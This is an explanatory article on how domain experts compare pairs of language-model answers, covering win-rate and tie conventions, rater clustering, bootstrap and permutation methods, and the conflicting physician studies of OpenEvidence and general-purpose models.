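# Side-by-side comparison of language-model answers by domain experts: design, win rates, rater agreement and mixed-effects tests

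## What a side-by-side comparison is and how a win rate is computed

A side-by-side comparison is a test in which a person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing by itself, and education researchers later used the idea to grade essays. Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can vote between answers from two anonymous models, made the method popular for evaluating large language models. For answers on specialised subjects such as medicine or law, researchers look for voters who work in the field.

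Each verdict is a vote, the person who casts it is a rater, and a system's win rate is the share of votes it receives. The win rate is easy to calculate, but ties cause problems, as does having the same raters and questions appear repeatedly in the data.

### One question, two answers

Feng, Patel and colleagues ran a typical side-by-side comparison in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. For each question, software picked two of the four systems at random, showed their answers as A and B in random order, hid the vendors' names and formatted both texts the same way. A physician whose specialty matched the question then read both answers and voted.

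The random order guards against bias toward one position on the screen. This bias can be large, at least in model judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such judges each compared 1,200 pairs of answers twice, once in each order. The most consistent judge picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and the least consistent in 53%. In those pairs, swapping the order changed the winner. Human raters may well be more consistent. Either way, when the order is random, a habit of picking the left-hand answer adds noise but favours neither system in the long run.

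Hiding the source matters because people judge the label along with the text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labeled "human" as more reliable and more empathic than advice labeled "AI", though no easier to understand. The effects were small, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which used literary passages, a label shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points toward the text they believed a human had written.

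Raters can still guess who wrote an answer after the name is removed. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed authorship at about chance level, but gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, raters could reliably identify the chatbot's answers, so the blinding failed. Style can also reveal the source. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, noted that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Feng and colleagues worried that citations could reveal the source too, so they based their main analysis on answers without them.

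There is some evidence that blinding has little effect on ratings. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five physicians to rate model answers with and without knowing the source, and the median score was 4 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90). But the two stages used different cases, and in the unblinded stage the physicians had themselves questioned the models, so the study is a weak test of blinding.

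### Why experts, and why two answers at once

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a page of advice on which blood tests a patient needs each year after weight-loss surgery has no answer key, because many different pages would be acceptable and some would be subtly wrong. Outcomes can't replace the key either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strong legal brief that loses because the facts are bad. Exams also miss much of what professionals ask. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians put their own questions to pairs of models, and only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical exams test. Evaluating such answers therefore takes someone who knows the subject and can see, for instance, that a fluent recommendation is dangerous.

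An expert could also score each answer on its own, which is common in health care. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated model answers. They found that five-point scales were common and that panels generally had five members or fewer.

*JudgmentBench* tests side-by-side comparison against rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal work for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as precision and depth. Fifty-one practising lawyers compared two pieces of work on some tasks and, on others, scored each piece against a rubric, a checklist of criteria with points attached. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the piece from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores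 put a pair in the right order 54.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.73. The rubric scores may have been less accurate partly because work from two different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of individual criteria.

A large caveat is that the better work was also longer. When the researchers reversed which of the two pieces was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The experiment cannot show whether lawyers are biased toward long documents or whether careful legal work takes more words.

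A paired vote ranks two answers but, unlike a score, doesn't measure the quality of either, so one can win even when both are bad. It also doesn't record why the rater chose that answer.

### Three kinds of ballot

The simplest ballot is a forced choice between A and B. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared pairs of short stories by language models and could not call a pair equal. A reader with no preference has to pick more or less at random, which pulls the win rate toward 50%.

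Other ballots also let raters vote for a tie when the two answers are about equal. The clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) had that option when they compared two replies to each of 100 patient posts. Some ballots also separate "equally good" from "equally bad". MedArena offers "tie" and "neither". Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) offered "neutral" and "none" in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*. They argue that without "none", a physician may feel pressed to endorse the less bad of two unacceptable answers.

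Feng and colleagues used a five-point preference scale: A much better, A somewhat better, about equal, B somewhat better, B much better. In the main analysis they counted either "much better" or "somewhat better" as a win. When only "much better" counted, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank from 24.7 to 9.6 points, because most physicians who preferred its answers preferred them mildly.

### From votes to a win rate

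Suppose 100 raters compare systems X and Y, and X gets 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties. Four summaries of these votes are common.

| Summary | Calculation | Result for X |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties dropped | 45 / (45 + 30) | 60% |
| Win rate, ties counted as half | (45 + 12.5) / 100 | 57.5% |
| Win rate, ties reported separately | 45 / 100 | 45%, beside 30% losses and 25% ties |
| Win difference | (45 − 30) / 100 | +15 points |

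Model X's win difference is the share of votes it wins minus the share it loses. It runs from −100% (X always loses) to 100% (X always wins), and is zero when X wins as often as it loses.

All four describe the same votes, yet a reader who sees only "60%" and a reader who sees only "45%" may come away with opposite impressions. When ties stay in the denominator, the relevant comparison is with the other system's win rate, not 50%. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to the model GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest equal. Dropping the ties gives OpenEvidence a win rate of about 75%, and counting each tie as half a win gives about 65%.

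Dropping ties has the opposite fault, because it hides how often raters had no preference. Six wins, four losses and 90 ties also give a win rate of 60%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 51%, and the win difference is +2 points.

Each of these last two measures can be calculated from the other. If W, L and T are the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and N is their total, then T = N − W − L, so the half-tie win rate (W + T/2)/N equals 1/2 + (W − L)/(2N), which is 50% plus half the win difference. In the example, this gives 50% + 7.5% = 57.5%. The half-tie win rate is also the win rate we would expect if raters had to choose a side and the undecided ones split evenly.

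Some papers use other conventions. *MeditronFO* (2026), which uses models as judges, defines the win rate as wins plus half the ties, where a tie means that the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Patwardhan and colleagues use "wins or ties" as their headline figure, which gives each tie full credit and would put X at 70%. Kocaman and colleagues report that physicians preferred one of their company's models over GPT-4o "45% to 92% more often". The 92% is the relative difference between two vote shares. On clinical relevance in summaries, physicians chose the company's model 48% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, and 48 is 92% more than 25. By the same calculation, X beats Y "50% more often".

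### Questions, raters and clustering

A study's votes can be arranged in a grid with one row per question and one column per rater. In the invented grid below, four raters compare X and Y on five questions, and each cell holds the rater's choice.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Votes for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | X | X | X | X | 4 of 4 |
| Question 2 | X | X | X | Y | 3 of 4 |
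| Question 3 | X | Y | X | Y | 2 of 4 |
| Question 4 | X | X | Y | Y | 2 of 4 |
| Question 5 | X | Y | Y | Y | 1 of 4 |
| Votes for X | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 12 of 20 |

X's win rate is 60%. Rater 1 always picks X, rater 4 rarely does, and all four raters pick X on question 1, perhaps because Y made a serious mistake there. The win rate would be 47% without rater 1, 73% without rater 4, and 50% without question 1.

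Votes on the same question, or by the same rater, resemble one another. This is called clustering, and it means the votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. Suppose seven raters each vote on 60 questions, for 420 votes in all, and the true win rate is near 50%. If the votes were independent, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one) would be 2.4 points. If the seven raters always agreed with one another on each question, the study would have only 60 separate results and the standard error would be 6.5 points. If each rater always voted for the same system, there would be only seven separate results and the standard error would be 19 points. Real studies fall between these extremes.

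How much a researcher can learn about clustering depends on how full the grid of raters and questions is. In the short-story study, all seven readers judged all 60 pairs, so the researchers can separate a reader's habits from the peculiarities of a story, but the 420 votes cover only 60 pairs. Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 votes on 620 questions, about 1.9 per question. Their 149 physicians cast about eight votes each on average, so the grid is only about 1% full. Two physicians who judged the same question often saw different pairs of systems, because the software drew a pair separately for each vote. MedArena has the least overlap, since clinicians vote on questions they wrote themselves and normally no second rater sees the same answers. For the same number of votes, a sparse grid covers far more questions, which protects the result against an unlucky choice of questions, but it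 provides much less information about whether the raters would have agreed.

### Precision, agreement and generalisation

A win rate of 60% could come out higher or lower if the researchers gathered their votes again. They show how precise the figure is with an interval around it, often computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and recomputes the win rate each time. When votes are clustered, the bootstrap must resample whole questions or whole raters, because resampling single votes treats them as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow.

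The precision of a win rate is separate from how much the raters agree with one another. A standard measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which captures how far agreement among several raters exceeds what chance would produce. If ten thousand raters each toss a coin, the win rate will be very close to 50%, but the raters will agree no more than chance would predict. Three raters who vote alike on all eight questions in a comparison agree perfectly, though eight new questions might still overturn their win rate. Raters can also agree and be wrong, and Yang and colleagues warn that they can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

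A preference found in one study may not hold for other raters or other questions, and the study can provide better evidence for one than for the other. The short-story study compared models trained to reason at length before they answer with models without that training. Individual readers chose the reasoning model's story from 36.7% to 80% of the time, so seven other readers could easily have produced a different average. The September 2026 version of the paper, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, reports results from resampling story pairs and from resampling readers. Ten combinations of model pair and criterion showed a statistically significant preference when story pairs were resampled, but only five did when readers were resampled. A mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each reader and each pair its own shift, handles both sources of variation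 in one calculation, but it still uses data only from the readers who took part. With only seven readers, the paper makes no claim about readers in general.

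## 149 physicians compare four clinical AI systems, with bootstrapped win rates

Physicians in the United States send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. Feng and colleagues compared its answers with those of three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They published the questions, answers and votes as Real-POCQi, short for real-world point-of-care queries. The physicians who voted preferred OpenEvidence by a wide margin. In the same month, a paper in *Nature Medicine* found that OpenEvidence does worse than general-purpose models, so the details of both designs matter.

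### Where the questions and raters came from

OpenEvidence collected the data under a plan agreed with the researchers. The sample included 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without, all typed in by physicians between June 7 and June 14, 2026. It excluded follow-up questions, questions not in English, anything that might identify a patient, and tasks such as translation. Claude Opus 4.6 then slightly reworded each question so that no physician's exact words would appear in the public set. Every specialty had the same quota, so the sample is spread more evenly across medicine than the platform's real traffic.

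To find raters, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians from a commercial database between June 16 and June 21. Each physician's specialty came from a national registry, and the survey software gave physicians up to 18 questions from their own field. Most studies instead ask a handful of physicians to judge questions from all over medicine, so a dermatologist may well miss an error in a cardiology answer that a cardiologist would catch. In total, 149 physicians took part, and 620 of the 3,600 sampled questions received at least one vote.

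The software randomly assigned two-thirds of the physicians (100) to see only the text of the answers and the rest (49) to see text with citations, and each physician stayed in the same display mode throughout. On each pair of answers, the physician gave five verdicts:

- accuracy: which answer is more factually accurate
- clinical utility: which is more useful for providing good care
- source quality: which rests on more authoritative material
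- verifiability: which is easier to verify
- completeness: which addresses the question more fully

The median physician spent 127 seconds on a pair of answers. The researchers excluded 18 votes made in less than ten seconds, reasoning that nobody can read two answers that fast. This removes votes from physicians who clicked straight through, but not from those who skimmed for 20 seconds.

The researchers cared most about how OpenEvidence compares with the other systems, so they gave it a weight of 1/3, more than an equal share, when randomly drawing the systems for each pair. It appeared in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons (64%), where an even draw would have put it in half. As a result, the general-purpose models were paired with OpenEvidence in 47% of their comparisons instead of 33%. If OpenEvidence is the strongest system, this makes the other three look worse than they are, so the analysis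 has to correct for it.

The correction is to calculate a system's win difference against each of its three opponents separately, then average the three with equal weight. Feng and colleagues call the result the one-vs-rest win difference. They chose it as the main measure, and set the rest of the statistical plan, before they had any data to analyse. The statistician who ran the analysis did not know which system was which.

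### The win differences and the checks on them

OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy with text only was +24.7 points and GPT-5.5's was −21.1, while Claude's and Gemini's were close to zero. The table shows this result and the checks Feng and colleagues ran on it, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Accuracy win difference | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
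| Main analysis, text only | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) |
| Text with citations | +35.7 (27.8 to 43.5) | −15.3 (−26.5 to −4.1) | −11.2 (−22.7 to 0.5) | −9.3 (−21.0 to 2.4) |
| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 (5.4 to 13.9) | −12.6 (−18.1 to −7.3) | +2.8 (−2.1 to 7.8) | +0.2 (−4.9 to 5.3) |
| System's answer was the longer one | +35.9 (29.5 to 42.1) | +2.1 (−13.7 to 19.1) | +7.1 (−1.4 to 16.0) | +6.1 (−1.4 to 13.6) |
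| System's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 (9.3 to 25.0) | −23.2 (−30.1 to −16.4) | −20.9 (−30.8 to −10.9) | −25.5 (−36.0 to −15.2) |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 (27.3 to 40.4) | −21.4 (−29.9 to −13.2) | −5.8 (−14.7 to 3.2) | −4.4 (−13.1 to 3.9) |
| Raters without an account | +22.6 (15.4 to 29.7) | −16.2 (−25.6 to −6.6) | −3.6 (−12.5 to 5.4) | −4.6 (−13.9 to 4.4) |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 (3.3 to 25.3) | −8.0 (−21.4 to 5.5) | −9.1 (−20.4 to 2.4) | −2.9 (−18.5 to 11.6) |

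Win rates depend heavily on answer length. Claude's win difference is 28 points higher when its answer is the longer of the two, and Gemini's is 32 points higher. Both gaps are bigger than OpenEvidence's lead. OpenEvidence still wins when its answer is shorter, so length can't explain all of its lead. Length may explain much of GPT-5.5's last place, since GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs and roughly broke even when it wrote the longer one. As with the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, the data don't show whether the physicians preferred length itself or the extra content.

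Physicians who already had an OpenEvidence account preferred it more strongly than those who didn't. They may recognise its style, or they may have signed up because they like that kind of answer. The lead among non-users is still 22.6 points, which is reassuring. (Both figures combine the two display modes, which is why their average is higher than the 24.7 from text alone.)

The raters also compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. These questions did not come from OpenEvidence's users, and OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. With only 389 votes, the interval is wide and overlaps the interval from the main comparison, but a drop is what one would expect if the platform's own questions suit its product.

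OpenEvidence also won on the other four dimensions, by 26 to 39 points in the text-only mode. Its biggest lead was on source quality, even though these raters could not see the citations. They may have judged by the guidelines and journals named in the text, or they may have picked the answer they liked and rated it higher on everything. When citations were visible, the lead on source quality grew to 59.3 points. This could be because the citations are better or because they revealed which system wrote the answer.

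### The bootstrap, step by step

The +24.7 would have been somewhat different if other questions had landed in the sample. To estimate how different, one would ideally repeat the study many times. The bootstrap imitates this by treating the questions in hand as a stand-in for all the questions that could have been drawn. Feng and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole questions, and the procedure goes like this:

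1. Draw questions at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some questions come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Keep all the votes on every question drawn. A question that comes up twice brings its votes twice.
3. Work out the system's win difference against each opponent and average the results with equal weight, so that every pair of systems counts the same.
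4. Write down the answer and repeat from step 1, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the answers. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Here is a small invented case. System X faces Y and Z on five questions, and raters cast ten votes.

| Question | X against Y | X against Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win, win | tie |
| 2 | win | loss |
| 3 | no votes | win |
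| 4 | tie, loss | no votes |
| 5 | win | tie |

X has four wins, one loss and one tie against Y, for a win difference of 3/6, or +50%. It has one win, one loss and two ties against Z, for a win difference of zero. The average of the two is +25%. Pooling the ten votes would give 3/10, or +30%, which is higher because X was compared with Y, the weaker opponent, more often.

Now draw five questions with replacement, four times over:

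| Questions drawn | X against Y | X against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 6/6 = +100% | 0/5 = 0% | +50% |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0/6 = 0% | 0/3 = 0% | 0% |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2/5 = +40% | 2/4 = +50% | +45% |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2/5 = +40% | −1/4 = −25% | +7.5% |

Question 1 strongly affects the result. X looks dominant when that question is drawn twice, and X's lead mostly disappears when it isn't drawn. With only five questions, the interval would be too wide to be useful. With several hundred, no single question has much effect, and the interval narrows to about six points either side, as it does for OpenEvidence's accuracy figure.

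*Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, uses a simpler bootstrap. It tested AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google, on the cases of 204 real heart patients. Four subspecialist cardiologists compared AMIE's written assessments with those of general cardiologists, without knowing which was which, and could vote for a tie. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times, each time computing the share preferring AMIE minus the share preferring the cardiologist, and called a difference significant if zero fell below the fifth percentile. By this test, AMIE did better on five of ten criteria and not significantly differently on the other five, though it made clinically significant errors more often.

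That test is easier to pass than the one in Real-POCQi because it drops ties, which enlarges the margin, and uses the fifth percentile, which is the lower end of a 90% interval. A result can therefore pass it and fail with a 95% interval. O'Sullivan and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the votes on a patient together when they resampled.

### Resampling votes, questions, raters or both

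The choice of what to draw at random depends on what the interval is supposed to cover. The grid in the previous section, with four raters voting on the same five questions and X winning 12 of the 20 votes, is small enough to use for comparing the options.

Take raters first. The four raters chose X five, three, three and one times. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely ways to draw four raters with replacement, and counting them gives every possible win rate:

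| Win rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways out of 256 | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 256 draws, one (0.4%) gives 20% and nine (3.5%) give 30% or lower. The 2.5th percentile is therefore 30%, where the interval starts, and by symmetry it ends at 90%. Similar counting gives 40% to 85% for resampling questions and 40% to 80% for resampling single votes.

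The standard errors show the pattern more clearly.

| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error of the 60% win rate | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes | 11.0 points | A new set of unrelated votes, which no real study would collect |
| Questions | 11.4 points | New questions, same raters |
| Raters | 14.1 points | New raters, same questions |
| Questions and raters | 19.4 points | New questions and new raters |

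The last row uses the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Owen (2007) developed in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* for data such as film ratings, where the same customers rate the same films. It draws questions and raters separately, then keeps the drawn raters' votes on the drawn questions. If a question is drawn three times and a rater twice, that rater's vote on that question counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the same method for experiments where participants respond to a shared set of items, and notes that a drawn participant may have no response to a drawn item.

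No bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for such data. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved this in 2000. Owen worked out how far off the various methods are. Suppose that a vote depends on the question, the rater and some leftover noise, with variances σ²Q, σ²R and σ²E, and that there are N votes. Let νQ be the number of votes on the same question as a typical vote, counting itself, and νR the number by the same rater. Then the variance of the average is:

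- in truth: (νQ σ²Q + νR σ²R + σ²E) / N
- when single votes are resampled: about (σ²Q + σ²R + σ²E) / N
- when both questions and raters are resampled: about ((νQ + 2) σ²Q + (νR + 2) σ²R + 3σ²E) / N

Resampling single votes ignores νQ and νR, so it can greatly underestimate the variance. In a data set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, Owen found that the typical rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings and its customer with 646. The pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance, by at most a factor of three. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended it to any number of overlapping groupings. Their method gives each member of a grouping, such as each rater, a random weight, and weights each observation by the product of its members' weights. That would suit a study where the same people wrote the answers to many cases, since the writers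 are then a third source of clustering.

In the small grid, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a standard error of 19.4 points for new questions and new raters, close to the 18.7 points from the classical analysis of variance.

### What happens when the physicians are resampled

Feng and colleagues also ran their bootstrap by resampling raters instead of questions. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead hardly changed, at +24.6 points, and its interval of 18.4 to 30.7 was nearly identical to the one from resampling questions.

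Claude's figure went from −1.5 points in the main analysis, indistinguishable from zero, to −7.5 (−14.9 to −0.3) in the rater-level analysis, which looks like a significant deficit. Changing what the bootstrap resamples should affect the width of the interval but not the estimate, so the likely explanation is a difference in weighting. When all pairs of systems count equally, the four win differences must add up to zero, because every win for one system is a loss for another. The main figures do (24.7 − 21.1 − 1.5 − 2.1 = 0), but the rater-level figures add up to −10.4. If each rater-level figure is multiplied by the number of comparisons its system took part in, the total is close to zero, as it would be for raw, unweighted votes. It therefore seems that the rater-level analysis left out the correction for OpenEvidence's extra appearances, and that Claude looks worse there because it met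 OpenEvidence more often.

Resampling raters didn't widen OpenEvidence's interval, apparently because clustering was mild. From the averages and spreads that Feng and colleagues report, νQ is about 2.8 and νR about 9.9, so the rater-level interval should have been noticeably wider if physicians differed consistently in how much they like OpenEvidence. A rough calculation that treats all the votes as independent also gives about six points either side. Mild clustering makes sense, given that most questions had only one or two votes, and that two votes on one question often concerned different pairs of systems.

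The researchers did not run the pigeonhole bootstrap, but Owen's formulas imply that its variance would be roughly the sum of the variances from resampling questions, raters and single votes. Those three are about equal here, so the interval would be √3 (about 1.7) times as wide as the interval from any one of them, running from roughly +14 to +35. That is probably too wide, since the pigeonhole bootstrap overstates the variance most when votes are sparse and noisy. Even so, the whole interval is above zero, so OpenEvidence would still lead.

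### The permutation test

The study's p-values come from a different method, a permutation test. The test assumes the systems do not differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a win difference at least as large as the one observed.

If two systems are equally good, a vote for one could just as easily have gone to the other. So the test swaps the winner and loser of each non-tied vote with probability one half, then recomputes the win difference. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these win differences that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

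Suppose X gets eight wins, two losses and five ties against Y. The test leaves out the ties and counts the other ten comparisons as tosses of a fair coin. Eight or more heads come up in 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, and eight or more tails in another 56, so the two-sided p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.11. With 500 ties instead of five, the p-value would be the same but the win difference would be tiny, which is a good reason to read the two together.

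One of the test's two assumptions is that votes are independent, even when they concern the same question or come from the same physician. Suppose the ten decisive votes came from five questions with two raters each, who agreed every time. Then there are really only five coin flips, four of them heads, and the p-value is 0.375. A test that allowed for this would flip all the votes on a question together, but Feng and colleagues describe flipping winners pair by pair. That probably matters little here, because clustering was mild and OpenEvidence's p-values are all below 0.001.

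The other assumption is that no system is better than any other in any pairing. The researchers set out to test a weaker hypothesis, that a system's wins and losses balance out over its three opponents. A system that usually beats one opponent and loses equally often to another could fit that hypothesis but would violate the assumption. The coin flips would then spread the results out a bit more than they should, making the test slightly cautious.

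The intervals and p-values come from different procedures, so they can lead to different conclusions in borderline cases. On the HealthBench questions, Claude's win difference on verifiability is −12.9, with an interval from −25.2 to 0.0. Although the interval reaches zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level in the permutation test.

The main analysis also contains 20 tests, for four systems on five dimensions. If the systems did not differ, about one of the 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The results for OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 are too strong for this to matter, but Claude's −8.6 on verifiability is barely significant and could easily be due to chance.

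### Who ran the survey, who replied and who asked

OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the raters. None of the authors works for the company, and the blinded analysis and public data limit how much it could have influenced the results. But one author, Anupam Jena, is also the corresponding author of an October 2026 *JAMA* study on how clinicians use OpenEvidence, and three of that study's authors are from the company.

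Companies tend to win the comparisons they run themselves. Doximity (2026), which offers physicians a rival assistant called DoxGPT, reported that physicians picked DoxGPT's answer as the best in 61% of 1,315 side-by-side evaluations, OpenEvidence's in 26% and ChatGPT's in 10%. Their reasons included faster responses and the absence of full-screen advertisements. Physicians reading anonymous text could hardly have known about either, so the comparison probably wasn't blinded and deserves less weight than Real-POCQi.

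The response rate is a bigger worry. Of the 12,000 physicians contacted, 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished. The rate was 1.6% among those with OpenEvidence accounts and 1.0% among the others. Physicians who volunteer to grade AI answers may be keener on AI than most, or more interested in OpenEvidence. Resampling the raters doesn't correct for this, because it only estimates how the result would vary among physicians like the 149 who took part, and the other 98.8% may differ from them.

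The questions raise a similar problem. Physicians with several tools will take each question to the one they expect to answer it best, so Real-POCQi contains questions that physicians thought OpenEvidence would answer well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the company has tuned its system for these users, so its good results should not be surprising.

Specialty matching also means that the rater may not resemble the clinicians who ask such questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the *JAMA* study, which covered about 950,000 clinicians and found that they often use OpenEvidence for topics outside their own field. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% depending on specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. If an emergency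 physician asks about kidney disease, a nephrologist is the right person to say whether the answer is accurate, but may be a poor judge of whether the emergency physician would find it useful. The accuracy result is therefore the most trustworthy, and the clinical utility result is less secure. Feng and colleagues make much the same point.

The OpenEvidence result also applies only to the version available on June 15. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company had introduced three new models by September.

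### The opposite result in *Nature Medicine*

On June 12, 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at the hospital system NYU Langone Health, published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. They compared two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

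Their study had three parts, and Dennstädt gave the scores in *Medicine*. On 500 exam-style questions, Gemini got 97.4% right, GPT-5.2 94.2%, Claude 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On 500 HealthBench questions, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. The third part, the closest to Real-POCQi, used 100 questions that physicians had put to NYU Langone's internal GPT service. Twelve physicians who did not know the source of the answers scored them from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The three general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62. Google's AI search summaries, included because physicians see them all the time, averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general-purpose models were also ahead on most individual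 questions. The physicians' safety scores did not differ significantly.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the dispute that followed the study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, objecting that the general-purpose models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and OpenEvidence had refused. Oermann replied that the team stands by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and not reproducible.

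The contamination objection applies to the two benchmarks but not to the 100 questions from physicians, which the researchers added after peer reviewers raised the same problem. Two outside specialists whom Spichak interviewed thought those questions were the most convincing part of the paper. Those questions are also the hardest part to reconcile with Real-POCQi.

| | Feng and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues (physicians' questions) |
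|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | OpenEvidence's users | A hospital's internal GPT service |
| Number of questions | 620 | 100 |
| Raters | 149 physicians in 36 states | 12 physicians |
| Specialty matching | Yes | None known |
| Task | Choose between two answers | Score one answer from 1 to 4 |
| Votes or scores | 1.9 per question | 3 per answer |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
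| Place of OpenEvidence | First of four | Fifth of six |

New model versions cannot fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both studies and was well ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, since the *Nature Medicine* paper was first submitted in December 2025, and raters may have seen its answers in a different form. Feng and colleagues used the company's programming interface to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that come from copying answers from the website. If the company did refuse the NYU team access, the team probably had to copy answers that way.

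The two studies may disagree because of where their questions came from. Each study took its questions from people who were using one of the systems compared, and in each study that kind of system won. Physicians may ask a general chatbot for different things, such as explanations or help with reasoning, than they ask of a tool that searches the literature. Each result could then be correct for the questions its study used.

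HealthBench is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because both teams used it. In the *Nature Medicine* paper, where a panel of three AI models marked the benchmark answers, OpenEvidence scored about 17 points below Gemini. When Feng's specialists compared answers to a different selection of HealthBench questions, they preferred OpenEvidence on all five dimensions. This reversal suggests that the method of judging matters a great deal. The use of model judges can't explain it alone, because the ones that Feng and colleagues tried also tended to put OpenEvidence first when they compared pairs. One remaining explanation is the scoring of single answers against set criteria, which gives credit only for what the criteria cover and was less accurate than paired comparison in *JudgmentBench*. Another is the choice of raters, since twelve physicians scoring questions from many fields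 may reward clear and fluent writing more than specialists do.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. The Real-POCQi answers are public, so a new group of physicians could score them one at a time using the NYU team's published rubric. Having specialists compare pairs of answers to the NYU questions would require the NYU researchers' cooperation, because they have released only a sample of the questions.

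## How far clinicians agree, measured by Fleiss' kappa

The physicians recruited by Feng and colleagues seldom judged the same pair of answers, so the study is a poor test of whether physicians agree. A panel whose members all vote on the same pairs is a better test.

### Six clinicians and 100 patient posts

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* describes such a panel. The researchers had trained a small language model to reply to people seeking mental health support. To find out whether clinicians preferred its replies to the original model's, they recruited six licensed mental health clinicians at $300 an hour and showed them 100 Reddit posts asking for help. Each post came with one reply from each model, in random order and without the models' names.

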